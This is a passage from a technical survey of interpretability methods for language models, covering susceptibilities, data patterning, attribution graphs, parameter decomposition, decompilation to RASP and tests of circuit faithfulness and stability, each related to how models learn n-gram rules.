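The most convincing check uses three more models trained from different random initializations. Their induction circuits involve different heads, but in each model the second component again put the circuit's heads on one side. A random division of eight heads into two groups has about a 1 in 128 chance of matching a given division, so four matches in each layer would be very unlikely by chance.

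A separate analysis used susceptibilities to whole collections of text at 29 points in training. Its second component had a larger share, 10.76%, and mainly contrasted the six second-layer multigram heads with one previous-token head. The induction heads stood out only in the third component, which had a share of 1.63%. These results agree with the main analysis about the multigram heads but confirm the induction circuit less strongly.

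Together, these checks make it likely that the separation is real, but the researchers already knew which heads belonged to the circuit. Someone looking for an unknown circuit would have to decide which of several small components to trust.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) used the same measure to follow the 3-million-parameter model through training, plotting tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. The first principal component across all 16 heads accounted for 98.81% of the variance early on and 95.19% by the end, as the heads' responses became more varied. The plots also showed a new pattern in which spaces and line breaks formed a separate group, arranged by how many spaces came before them. This suggests that the model counts spaces, much as the "games" feature in GPT-2 small counts a repeated word.

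### Clusters of similar responses

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated susceptibilities for Pythia-14M, an ordinary transformer with 14 million parameters, on 780,000 tokens in context. They removed the component that all heads share, then linked each token to its nearest neighbours. They found 510 clusters with many links inside and few to the outside.

Some clusters contain a single token in one role, such as the exponent 2 in algebraic expressions. Others contain different tokens with a similar role, such as "thus" and "therefore". The slash has separate clusters for division, dates and web addresses. A unigram count would combine these slashes, and a literal n-gram rule would need separate patterns for dates with different numbers.

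Gordon and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why such clusters form. The true next-token probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. Singular value decomposition splits this table into a sum of simpler patterns, each pairing a group of contexts with a group of continuations. They proved that a token's susceptibilities are, up to a constant, a weighted sum of the model's responses to these patterns. The weights depend on how strongly each pattern connects the token to its context. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities.

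The patterns in this theory resemble the distributional categories that Nguyen suggested for future rules. Nobody can calculate these patterns for real text, because the table would need a row for every possible context. So it is still a hypothesis that each cluster corresponds to a strong pattern in the table.

About half of the clusters matched a sparse-autoencoder feature in Pythia-70M. The models differ in size, so a missing match could reflect a difference between the models or between the methods. The clusters also stayed coherent when Gordon and colleagues measured the same tokens in larger models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Baker and colleagues report that applying the method to all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B at one point in training costs about $5,000.

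### Changing the data to change the circuit

If susceptibilities predict how a model responds to its data, one should be able to use them to choose the data. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. Write dh for a list of small changes in the weight of each training token and dμ for the resulting changes in the heads' average φ_C. The response matrix χ, now with a row for each head, connects them:

dμ = χ dh

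To bring about a chosen change, one solves this equation for dh. The smallest solution is

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. If the target is a single component, the solution is to weight each token by its value on that component.

Wang and Murfet tried this on new copies of the 3-million-parameter model. Tokens with strongly negative values on the second component are mostly the second halves of repeated pairs. The researchers multiplied the loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and did not change the loss on tokens with positive values. Tokens in between got intermediate weights. For example, when the multiplier was 4, a token halfway along the range had a weight of 2.5. The researchers trained four models with each multiplier.

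With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier than normal and attended more strongly to the tokens that had followed earlier matches. The unmodified models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

This is a stronger test than a correlation between the induction heads and repeated pairs in a finished model, which could arise, for example, because both are sensitive to some third property of the text. The researchers used the susceptibilities to choose a change to the data before training, and the circuit responded in the predicted direction to both increases and decreases. They also measured the outcome from attention patterns, so the result doesn't depend on how one interprets a susceptibility.

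Even so, it would have been surprising if models had developed strong induction heads without any reward for predicting repeated pairs. Repeated pairs can also be identified from the text alone, so a comparison with models trained on tokens chosen that way would show how much the susceptibilities add. With a weight of 0, the intervention also changed the susceptibilities for word endings, parts of words, numbers and opening brackets. These side effects are plausible because the second component describes a balance between the induction circuit and the other heads.

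Patterning shows which data lead to a circuit, but finding out how the finished circuit computes a prediction still requires ablations and similar tests. The experiments also didn't target the multigram heads, which matter most for corpus n-grams. One could reduce the weight of "ago" after "years" during training and check whether 1:0 or another head still learns the phrase.

### Two rules that fit the same data

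In another experiment, Wang and Murfet used patterning to influence which of two rules a model learns. They trained small transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Testing the model on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned.

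The experiment again relies on the local learning coefficient. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower coefficient is more probable in a Bayesian analysis, by odds of roughly n^Δλ, where n is the number of training examples and Δλ is the difference between the coefficients. Ordinary training may not follow these odds exactly, but Wang and Murfet assumed it would tend towards the same solution. They looked for examples that would raise one rule's coefficient more than the other's.

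One such group consisted of correctly nested strings followed by two extra closing parentheses, which both rules reject. With more of these strings in the training data, all 100 retrained models learned to compare counts, and their average accuracy on the excluded strings fell from 0.310 to 0.004. A second group, with nearly equal counts, raised the average to 0.497, as the researchers had intended.

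Wang and Murfet had designed the examples used for the second result to raise the coefficient of the counting rule, but the coefficients of both rules fell, and that of the nesting rule fell further. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change but not its mechanism. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for an equation that describes very small changes.

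N-gram rules that nearly tie pose the same problem. Wang and Murfet could tell their two rules apart because they knew both and could build strings on which the rules give different results. A similar test for n-gram rules would need contexts where the nearly tied rules make clearly different predictions.

### When trigrams give way to grammar

Nguyen saw the TinyStories model move from shorter to longer n-gram rules, but his rules stop at seven tokens. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, studied a case in which a different kind of computation follows the trigram stage. The models, GPT-2-style transformers with 3 to 12 layers (roughly 9 to 19 million parameters), learned to predict the last token of sentences from an artificial grammar.

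The grammar starts with one hidden symbol and replaces it with two or three symbols from the next level. Three rounds of replacement produce a sentence of 8 to 27 tokens. Each level has eight symbols, and a quarter of all possible pairs and triples are grammatical. Suppose a sentence ends in "a b" and one unknown token. The last three tokens could form a triple, or "a" could belong to an earlier group and "b" could start a pair. The model receives only the tokens, so it has to infer the grouping.

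Parley calculated the loss that each level of knowledge should produce. Guessing among eight tokens gives a loss of ln 8, or 2.08. If the model knows that the sentence ends in a triple, about 8 × ¼ = 2 tokens could complete it, which gives ln 2, or 0.69. If it can't tell a triple from a pair, it has to allow for two sets of candidates. This would add another ln 2 if the sets never overlapped, but on average a quarter of the candidates are in both. The loss is then about

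ln 2 + ¾ ln 2 = 1.21

During training, the loss first levelled off near this value. It then fell to 0.69 and later to the values achievable with two and three levels of the grammar. These tests used sentences made up entirely of triples, which are very rare in the training data.

To find out what had changed inside the models, Parley trained linear classifiers to read the hidden symbols from the residual stream. When the loss had fallen from 1.21 to 0.69, the classifiers could now read the symbol for the second-last triple. Two complete triples in a row are good evidence that the sentence ends in a triple rather than a pair. The model still made a trigram prediction, but it had begun to use earlier tokens to decide when the trigram applied. Nguyen's account does not explain this selection step, which here depends on a hidden symbol that is not part of any literal n-gram rule.

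At the trigram stage, the last token could be predicted as well after the first few layers as at the end of the network. Later, in models with 6 and 12 layers, the symbol for the largest group became readable around the middle layer, and the second half of the network gradually improved the prediction. This resembles the inside–outside algorithm, the best possible method for this task. The algorithm first works upwards from the tokens to calculate how likely each hidden symbol is to produce each stretch of the sentence, then works downwards to combine these probabilities with the surrounding context.

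A classifier can find information in the stream that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses a hidden symbol, one could replace that symbol with another in the stream and check whether the prediction changes as the grammar requires. The models also predicted only the last token of each sentence, and the grammar is much more regular than English.

Within these limits, the study shows where n-gram rules stop being a good way to describe the model. They fit the first stage well, and a search for the closest rule might still find good matches later, since the trigram leaves only about two candidates. But sentences made up entirely of triples have more than 10¹⁶ possible versions, so a model can't learn to complete them by counting whole contexts. Predicting when such a model will choose one candidate over the other requires rules about the hidden symbols, each of which stands for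 many token sequences.

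## Splitting a whole model into parts that rules can be attached to

Most of the circuits described so far consist of whole attention heads, MLP blocks or neurons. The architecture defines these parts, so they are easy to find, but many of them do several unrelated things. For example, one of the bracket heads in the Timaeus model mostly helped with other patterns. According to a note on the visualization tool HeadVis in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal, a head can also behave quite differently on a specific dataset than on a broad range of text. It is hard to connect a head to an n-gram rule because ablating the head removes everything it does, and the rule may also depend on other heads.

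Several newer methods divide the model in other ways.

| method | what goes in | what comes out | what it could offer an n-gram rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| attribution graphs | a model with trained transcoders, and one prompt | a graph of the features that led to the prediction | the context tokens that the prediction depends on |
| parameter decomposition | a model and a large sample of text | small pieces of the weights, and which of them each token needs | specific weights to remove when testing the rule |
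| decompilation | a small model and the inputs for its task | a short program | the rule itself, if the model follows one |
| prompt-specific tracing | a model and one prompt | a graph of the signals that direct attention | a way to check whether the circuit changes when the rule does |

The studies behind these methods checked their results against the model's own behaviour, not against n-gram counts, so the last column lists possibilities.

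### Attribution graphs

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses its long list of features to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.

*Circuit Tracing* (2025) put a cross-layer transcoder in place of the MLP blocks of an 18-layer language model. To explain a prediction, researchers run the model on one prompt and draw an attribution graph. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the likely next tokens. An edge shows how much feature s contributed to feature t:

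edge(s → t) = a_s · w(s, t)

Here a_s is the strength of s on this prompt, and w(s, t) is the total weight of the connections from s to t.

The formula works only if t responds in proportion to s. Attention breaks this condition because a feature can also change the attention weights, and softmax makes that effect nonlinear. The method therefore records the attention weights on the prompt and treats them as constants. The graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why a head attended to the source token.

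*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size is not public. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction, which shows that the model copied the name. The graph does not show how the model found the right word to copy, which is the main thing one wants to know for prompts like this one.

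Kamath and colleagues fill this gap with QK attributions. Like Friedman and colleagues, they break the attention score into terms for pairs of autoencoder features, but they also keep the terms for biases and reconstruction errors, so the sum equals the exact score on a given prompt.

They also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge. For head h, this is

a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ W_OV,h v_s) · attention_h

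where v_s and v_t are the directions of the two features and attention_h is the head's attention from the position of t to the position of s. Between distant layers, the number of routes through different heads grows exponentially. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing autoencoder features at every layer, so that each edge passes through at most one attention block. The disadvantage is that the steps through MLP blocks are no longer linear, and an edge may describe the model only near that particular prompt.

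On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copy the name combine two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the first "Sally", but only when calculating attention scores for the most important heads. The model stopped copying and predicted common names for aunts instead. This required changing roughly 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when the researchers held the attention of the remaining heads fixed, perhaps because later heads otherwise compensate. Ablating a single head can therefore make a rule look less important than it is.

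A similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue" ends in "Aunt Mary", and the model predicts "Sue". At least two separate matches raise the attention score here. "Mary" matches a feature for the token after "Mary", and the feature for names of aunts and uncles matches itself. Matches on two literal tokens also raise the score in D'Angelo and colleagues' formula for induction heads. But in Haiku one of the matches is on a category, so counting literal n-grams in the prompt would miss part of what the heads do.

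QK attributions explain each position's score, but not how it competes with the others. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the competing scores by hand but don't yet have an automatic way to find the important ones. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) approaches the same problem by splitting the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts. A head gives a high score when a query and a key align in one of these parts.

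An attribution graph could help choose between n-gram rules that fit a prediction almost equally well. After "Roxy loved to", the rules ". ∗ loved to" and "loved to" both predicted "play". If the full stop affects the prediction, the graph should contain a path from it to the prediction, either directly or through an attention score. If the two rules' distributions differ enough, one could suppress the features on the full stop and check whether the prediction moves from P(w | . ∗ loved to) towards P(w | loved to).

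Building attribution graphs no longer requires access to a company's model. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have built them for open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. A model with public training data, such as one of the Pythia models, would be better for comparisons with n-gram counts. A graph may show one step where the model takes several, because a cross-layer feature can write directly to a late layer.

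### Cutting the weights into pieces

Transcoders use a network of a different design to describe what a model computes, while parameter decomposition splits the model's own weights into simpler pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* for a whole four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile.

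Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece U_c V_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix. Much like a neuron, it measures how strongly the input points in the direction V_c and outputs U_c scaled by that amount. The original matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder Δ is whatever the pieces leave out, and training keeps it small.

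There are endless ways to write a matrix as such a sum, so the method needs a criterion for a good one. It looks for pieces that the model can mostly do without on any given token. A second network reads the model's activations and assigns each piece a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every position. A piece with an importance of 0 should be removable, entirely or in part, without changing the output. To test this, the method multiplies each piece by a number m between g and 1:

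W′ = Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ, with g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

The remainder always has an importance of 0, so m_Δ can be anything from 0 to 1. Training penalizes differences between the predictions with W′ and with W. It also penalizes high importances, with an extra penalty for pieces that are important for many tokens, which favors splitting up pieces that have several functions.

The method is adversarial in how it chooses m. Suppose one piece raises the logit of "her" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that switches off all the supposedly unimportant pieces together would miss them, even though removing only one changes the logit by 3. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method draws some values of m at random and uses gradient ascent to search for the combination that does the most damage.

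Letting m vary also rules out a trivial solution. For each training text, one could invent a piece that produces the right output on that text and has an importance of 0 on all others. If only the important pieces were switched on, these invented pieces would reproduce the model perfectly without using anything from inside it. But when m varies, the pieces for other texts would interfere.

### What the decomposition keeps and loses

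The method could use up to 38,912 pieces for the 24 weight matrices in the attention and MLP blocks. Of these, 9,972 were ever noticeably important, and a token needed 205 of those on average, or about 2%. The table gives the loss for different versions of the model. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| version | loss | share of training |
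|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| every piece multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The simplified model's loss of 3.02 is close to the original's 2.71, but the original had already reached 3.02 after 8% of its training. Language models resemble short n-grams most closely early in training, so the simplified model could fit n-gram rules better than the original does just because it has lost some of what the original learned later. Comparisons with n-gram counts should therefore use the original model's predictions, and use the pieces only to test what those predictions depend on.

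The decomposition also fails under a longer adversarial search. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations of parts, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Some combinations of parts that the method labels unimportant are therefore very important. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal, since an adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from many unused parts, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

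One advantage of the method is that the number of pieces depends little on how many the researchers allow. When they varied the limit eightfold, the number stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. The number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the number allowed, partly because broad features split into narrower ones. A large enough transcoder might have a separate feature for a particular n-gram even if the model handles it with a general mechanism.

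The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is a reasonable place to look for bigrams, even though they left out the embedding and unembedding matrices, which seem to hold most of the bigram information in the models that Chang and Bergen studied. The decomposed model uses the same vectors for both matrices, so the direct path gives "Obama" after "Barack" the same logit as "Barack" after "Obama", apart from a rescaling. Its information about word order must therefore come mostly from the matrices that the researchers did decompose.

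### Pieces that cross attention heads

Several heads in the second layer attend to recent tokens. One of them directs about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. In the decomposition, one query piece and one key piece together raise attention to nearby positions in several heads, and both pieces are important on more than 96% of tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating any other query piece made no visible difference.

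Any rule that keeps the second-last token needs a mechanism like this. Removing the query piece should shift predictions from trigram statistics towards bigram statistics, at least where no other layer supplies the previous token. Ablating the previous-token head would be a weaker test because other heads would still supply some of the information.

The same layer contains something very close to a skip-gram rule. A query piece responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and a key piece responds to "it". When both are present, some heads attend from the verb back to "it", as in "it is" or "it seems", often even when the "it" belongs to an unrelated earlier sentence. A rule of the form "it … is" would therefore describe this better than a grammatical rule about subjects and verbs.

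### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces this prediction depends on, once with the adversarial test and once without it, then checked both sets. In the last column, the pieces outside the set are partly switched on in the most damaging combination that a short search found.

| pieces | number | probability of "her" with only these pieces | under adversarial ablation |
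|---|---|---|---|
| found with the adversarial test | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| found without it | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

The six pieces form the two strongest pathways in the larger set. One starts at "princess", where the first MLP block activates a piece that responds to female names and related words, among other things. Attention in the last layer, which generally attends to the previous token, then carries this information to "lost". The other pathway starts at "lost" and promotes pronouns that can follow a verb.

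These six pieces produce "her", even after "The lady lost", but they are not the whole circuit. They don't suppress the other predictions that the rest of the model would make, so they fail once other pieces are partly active. The search selected only for a high probability of "her", and the six pieces make it more likely than the full model does. An n-gram rule predicts the whole next-token distribution, so to compare the pieces with counts, one would search for pieces that reproduce that distribution, including those that keep the probability of "her" at 0.586.

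The researchers repeated the analysis for "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his". Of the 150 pieces needed for "princess", 95 were also needed here at the same position. The pathway from "prince" was less specific to one gender than the one from "princess". When the researchers ran the "princess" prompt with only the six main pieces for "prince", the model predicted "his". The model seems to treat "his" as the default and switch to "her" when the earlier word is female. Counts for "prince lost" might therefore fit the prediction well even though the model hardly uses the fact that a prince is male.

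Removing one piece from the "princess" pathway in the full model changed the top prediction to "his". If the new prediction depends mainly on "lost", it should be close to P(w | lost). Bushnaq and colleagues don't compare it with this or any other n-gram statistic. The comparison would take little work, since the counts can come from the same part of the Pile, and it would show whether the model then relies on a corpus statistic or on a general preference for male pronouns.

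Another experiment changed a rule instead of removing it. Some pieces in the third layer activate on a colon or similar character only when it begins an emoticon. The researchers rewrote the output of one such piece to promote "o", and the model began completing emoticons as surprised faces. They had chosen this task because the pieces were so specific. Fine-tuning on 947 examples gave the same result with fewer side effects. Still, the example is useful for rule selection, because a bigram count for the colon combines emoticons with lists and times of day, while this piece's activation shows when the emoticon statistics apply.

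Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, used an earlier version of the method that tests only random ablations. They recovered the induction circuit in a two-layer toy model trained to complete repeated pairs. Each query and key matrix needed only one piece, but the second layer's value matrix needed 11, probably because it has to distinguish 128 tokens.

They also decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. Suppressing a piece that was active on "Woods" in the first MLP block made "golf" much less likely, but the model could still name Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf. N-gram counts also depend on word order, so "Woods … golf" would be a good association to compare with skip-gram counts.

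### Turning a transformer into a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) try to recover a complete program. RASP is a family of small programming languages whose operations resemble the steps of a transformer. In their version, a program starts with two variables, the token and the position. A "select" operation computes attention scores, "aggregate" averages a variable using those scores, "project" turns a variable into logits, and another operation performs the computation of an MLP block.

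The first step rewrites the transformer, without simplifying it, so that each route through the network becomes a separate variable. For example, one variable might contain the tokens that a first-layer head has gathered, and another the same tokens after a second-layer head has moved them on. Multiplying the matrices along a route gives a single table, usually with rows and columns for tokens or positions. Elhage and colleagues built their QK and OV tables for one-layer models in the same way.

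The translation is exact if one can replace each normalization step with a fixed linear step. But the number of routes grows exponentially with depth. A one-layer model with four heads gives 56 lines of code, and a four-layer model with four heads per layer gives 16,201,616.

The second step shortens the program. Trainable gates switch off lines while keeping the predictions close to the original model's. The method then tries to replace the remaining tables and MLP functions with simple ones from a library, such as "the key equals the query". Huang and colleagues accept a program if, on at least 90% of inputs, it makes the same prediction as the model at every position scored in training. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the 56-line and 16-million-line programs both shrank to the same three lines.

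Here is the program for copying a string in which no token repeats, leaving out the handling of special tokens:

1. At each position, store the previous token.
2. Find the position whose stored token equals the current token, and retrieve the token there.
3. Predict the retrieved token.

This is the induction circuit, which the method found without any instruction to look for it.

### When decompilation succeeds

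Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models with one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected to find short programs only in models that still worked on the longer inputs. For each task, the table shows the model that did best on long inputs.

| tasks | models that worked on long inputs | of these, decompiled | other models | of these, decompiled |
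|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The method failed on three algorithmic tasks, which were copying strings with repeated tokens, binary addition, and deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s. On addition, the model got only half of the short problems right, so there may have been no good algorithm to find. But the method also failed for five formal-language models that were perfect or nearly perfect on long inputs. These models depended on the nonlinear part of the normalization, which the translation can't express. Failing to find a program is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't follow one.

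Some of the programs are n-gram rules. For one formal language, whose strings are a run of a's, then b's, and so on up to e, the program is a single table of which symbols can follow the current one. It is like a bigram table with "allowed" and "not allowed" in place of probabilities. For copying strings in which tokens can repeat but pairs of tokens can't, some models use a program that stores trigram statistics of the prompt in a variable with an entry for every possible triple. Others solve the same task with attention alone. The method can tell these two solutions apart, but comparing their outputs could not.

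Decompilation therefore comes closest to attaching a rule to a mechanism, but Huang and colleagues don't compare their tables with n-gram frequencies. They couldn't make that comparison for the formal languages, where the models learned only which symbols are allowed. An obvious next step is to decompile transformers trained on Markov chains. If all the chains share one bigram table, the program's logits should equal the logarithms of the table's probabilities, up to a constant for each current token. If each sequence has its own table, the program should count pairs of adjacent tokens in the prompt.

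Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, because ordinary text is too varied, but they think such programs might describe parts of one. The two-layer attention-only model from Timaeus could be a good test, since its program would have only about 3,000 lines before pruning. However, its 5,000-token vocabulary would give each table 25 million entries, and the method would need changes if the model encodes positions differently from GPT-2. The 90% criterion is too strict for ordinary text, since a single different prediction makes the whole input count as a failure. The variational distance at each token would be more suitable.

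### Circuits that change with the prompt

Nguyen's optimal rule can change from one token to the next, so a method that finds a separate circuit for each prompt may match it better than a program that has to work for every input. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace circuits from a single run of the model, without training transcoders or writing comparison prompts.

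They start from the parts that directly affect the prediction. For each head among these, they split the matrix W_QK into pairs of directions, one on the query side and one on the key side:

W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

where σ_k is the strength of pair k. A signal is what one earlier part of the model writes in one of these directions. The method removes the most influential signals, one after another, until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. The removed signals form the edges of the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the heads that sent them. It recalculates softmax after each removal, so it takes into account the competition between positions that QK attributions leave to manual inspection.

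Franco and colleagues studied prompts such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", where the model should predict "Mary". In GPT-2 small, the average circuit had 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 nodes and 639 edges for an earlier version of the method. The circuits fell into distinct groups, which depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M. The heads in different groups received different signals, so a model can use different mechanisms even for prompts with the same task and kind of answer.

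A language model wrote a short description of each signal, and another test checked whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than it fitted random text. About 63% of the signals passed in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2. A description only has to do better than chance to pass, so researchers probably understand a smaller share of the signals than these figures suggest.

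Franco and colleagues don't relate the groups to n-gram rules. One could do this by finding the optimal rule and the circuit for several thousand prompts, then checking whether prompts with the same rule tend to have similar circuits. Some agreement would be trivial because both depend on the wording, so one could shuffle the rules among prompts with similar wording to get a baseline. If the circuits matched the rules better than this baseline, one could try to predict the rule from the signals in the early layers. However, the method treats each MLP block as a single part, so it would not show where in a block the model stores an n-gram.

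## Testing whether a proposed link is real

A circuit and an n-gram rule can both fit the same prediction and still be unrelated. To show that the circuit computes the rule's statistic, a researcher needs evidence that the model's prediction depends on the circuit and that the circuit's contribution follows the n-gram counts. Interpretability researchers have fairly standard tests for the first, but not for the second.

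### Four criteria for a circuit

Suppose a model gives "to" a probability of 0.66 after "want", and a researcher attributes this to a few neurons that respond to "want", along with their input and output connections. The table applies four common criteria to this bigram circuit, with invented results.

| criterion | what it measures | example |
|---|---|---|
| necessity | how much of the behaviour disappears without the circuit | removing the neurons lowers the probability of "to" from 0.66 to 0.03 |
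| sufficiency | how much of the behaviour the circuit produces alone | with everything else switched off, "to" still has a probability of 0.60 |
| faithfulness | how closely the circuit's predictions match the model's | "a" and "some" also keep roughly the probabilities that the full model gives them |
| minimality | how small the circuit is | the circuit has 40 of the model's 10,000 connections |

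Barez and colleagues measure necessity as 1 minus the ratio of performance without the circuit to normal performance, which is 1 − 0.03/0.66, or 0.95. Sufficiency is the ratio for the circuit alone, 0.60/0.66, or 0.91. For faithfulness, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses the average of

KL( p_model(· | x) ‖ p_circuit(· | x, x̃) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, x is the prompt and x̃ is a corrupted copy, for example with "chinese" in place of "want". Connections inside the circuit carry their values from x, and all others carry their values from x̃. Other papers use "faithful" for a circuit that is both necessary and sufficient, so the word needs a definition each time.

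Circuits seldom do well on every test. Barez and colleagues report that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. They also recommend measuring specificity, the share of a circuit's total effect that falls on the target behaviour. If removing a bigram subnetwork leaves a model unable to write at all, the subnetwork has high necessity but low specificity.

The outcome also depends on which parts of the model count as the circuit and are kept. A strict test keeps only the chosen connections, while the looser and more common test keeps everything that the chosen heads and MLP blocks send out. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared the two tests on a copying task in five Pythia models. A set of shared connections reached an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62 under the strict test and 0.51 to 0.99 under the looser one. An n-gram circuit needs the strict test because a head that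 brings in "the" may also carry other information that isn't in the rule.

All of these criteria compare the circuit with the model, not with the corpus. Neurons that respond to any verb people often use with an infinitive could therefore pass every test on "want". The researcher would have to test many verbs to rule this out. If the circuit stores bigram statistics, the probability of "to" after "want", "hope" and "like" should follow the separate counts for the three pairs. If it applies a general rule about verbs, "to" should be about equally likely after all three.

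### How much a circuit depends on the prompts and settings

Many discovery methods score each connection on a set of prompts, average the scores and keep the connections with the highest averages. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) examined how much the resulting circuit depends on the researcher's choices. They measured the effect of every connection in GPT-2 small exactly, by changing its value and rerunning the model. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect. When they instead used a popular shortcut that estimates the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

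If models select among n-gram rules, some of this variation is expected. A connection that carries "the" to "dog" should matter where "the ∗ dog" influences the prediction and have little effect elsewhere. A good theory of rule selection should therefore predict part of the variation that averaging treats as noise.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated circuit discovery on 100 resampled datasets for each of three tasks, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.56 with resampled data, 0.79 with new datasets from the same source and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts.

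Changing the method's settings could make an even larger difference. On a task where the model had to complete a range of years with a later year than the first, two settings found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The circuits shared three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Each disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither was clearly better.

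An unstable result may also consist of poor circuits rather than several good ones. On the other two tasks, the circuits found under various settings disagreed with the same Llama model on 69–82% of prompts, so they explained little. Méloux and colleagues also note that better estimates might remove some of the instability. Until then, they recommend resampling the data at least 100 times and reporting the average overlap, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also want researchers to report how the result changes with the settings and with the strength of the intervention.

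### Different circuits for one mechanism

Low overlap between two circuits makes it hard to draw a definitive diagram, but the circuits may still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with sequences that contain five random words, a sixth word, ten others, and then the first five again. The model has to copy the sixth word. The words in each sequence came from one of four frequency bands in the training data, except in a fifth, mixed condition. The researchers extracted a circuit three times for each of these five conditions in each of five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

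The 75 circuits looked specialized. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were consistently bigger than those for common words. Circuits for the same band also overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands (0.385 against 0.366 in the largest model).

The researchers then added the connections found for only one band to those shared by all five conditions, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on other bands was 81–97% as large as on the band where they had found the connections. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to reach almost the full accuracy of the circuits. When the researchers copied the final position's residual stream from a sequence in one band into a sequence in another, the model gave the first sequence's answer at least 94% of the time.

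To check that these tests could detect a difference, the researchers trained ten small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. The first rule was to use in-context statistics by copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The second was to ignore the prompt and use a memorized, fixed table of token pairs (a bigram table).

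Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads after the first layer impaired only copying, while ablating the MLP blocks there impaired only the memorized table. The overlap between the circuits for the two rules was 0.21 in these models, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions with the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore distinguish a stored bigram from a copied one, at least in small models that learned the two separately.

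The negative result for word frequency has a narrower scope. The test could miss an advantage of less than about one to three percentage points, and it didn't examine individual features. It also tested copying, which needs the same procedure for every word, so stored n-grams might still depend on different neurons for rare and common words.

### One circuit for different mechanisms

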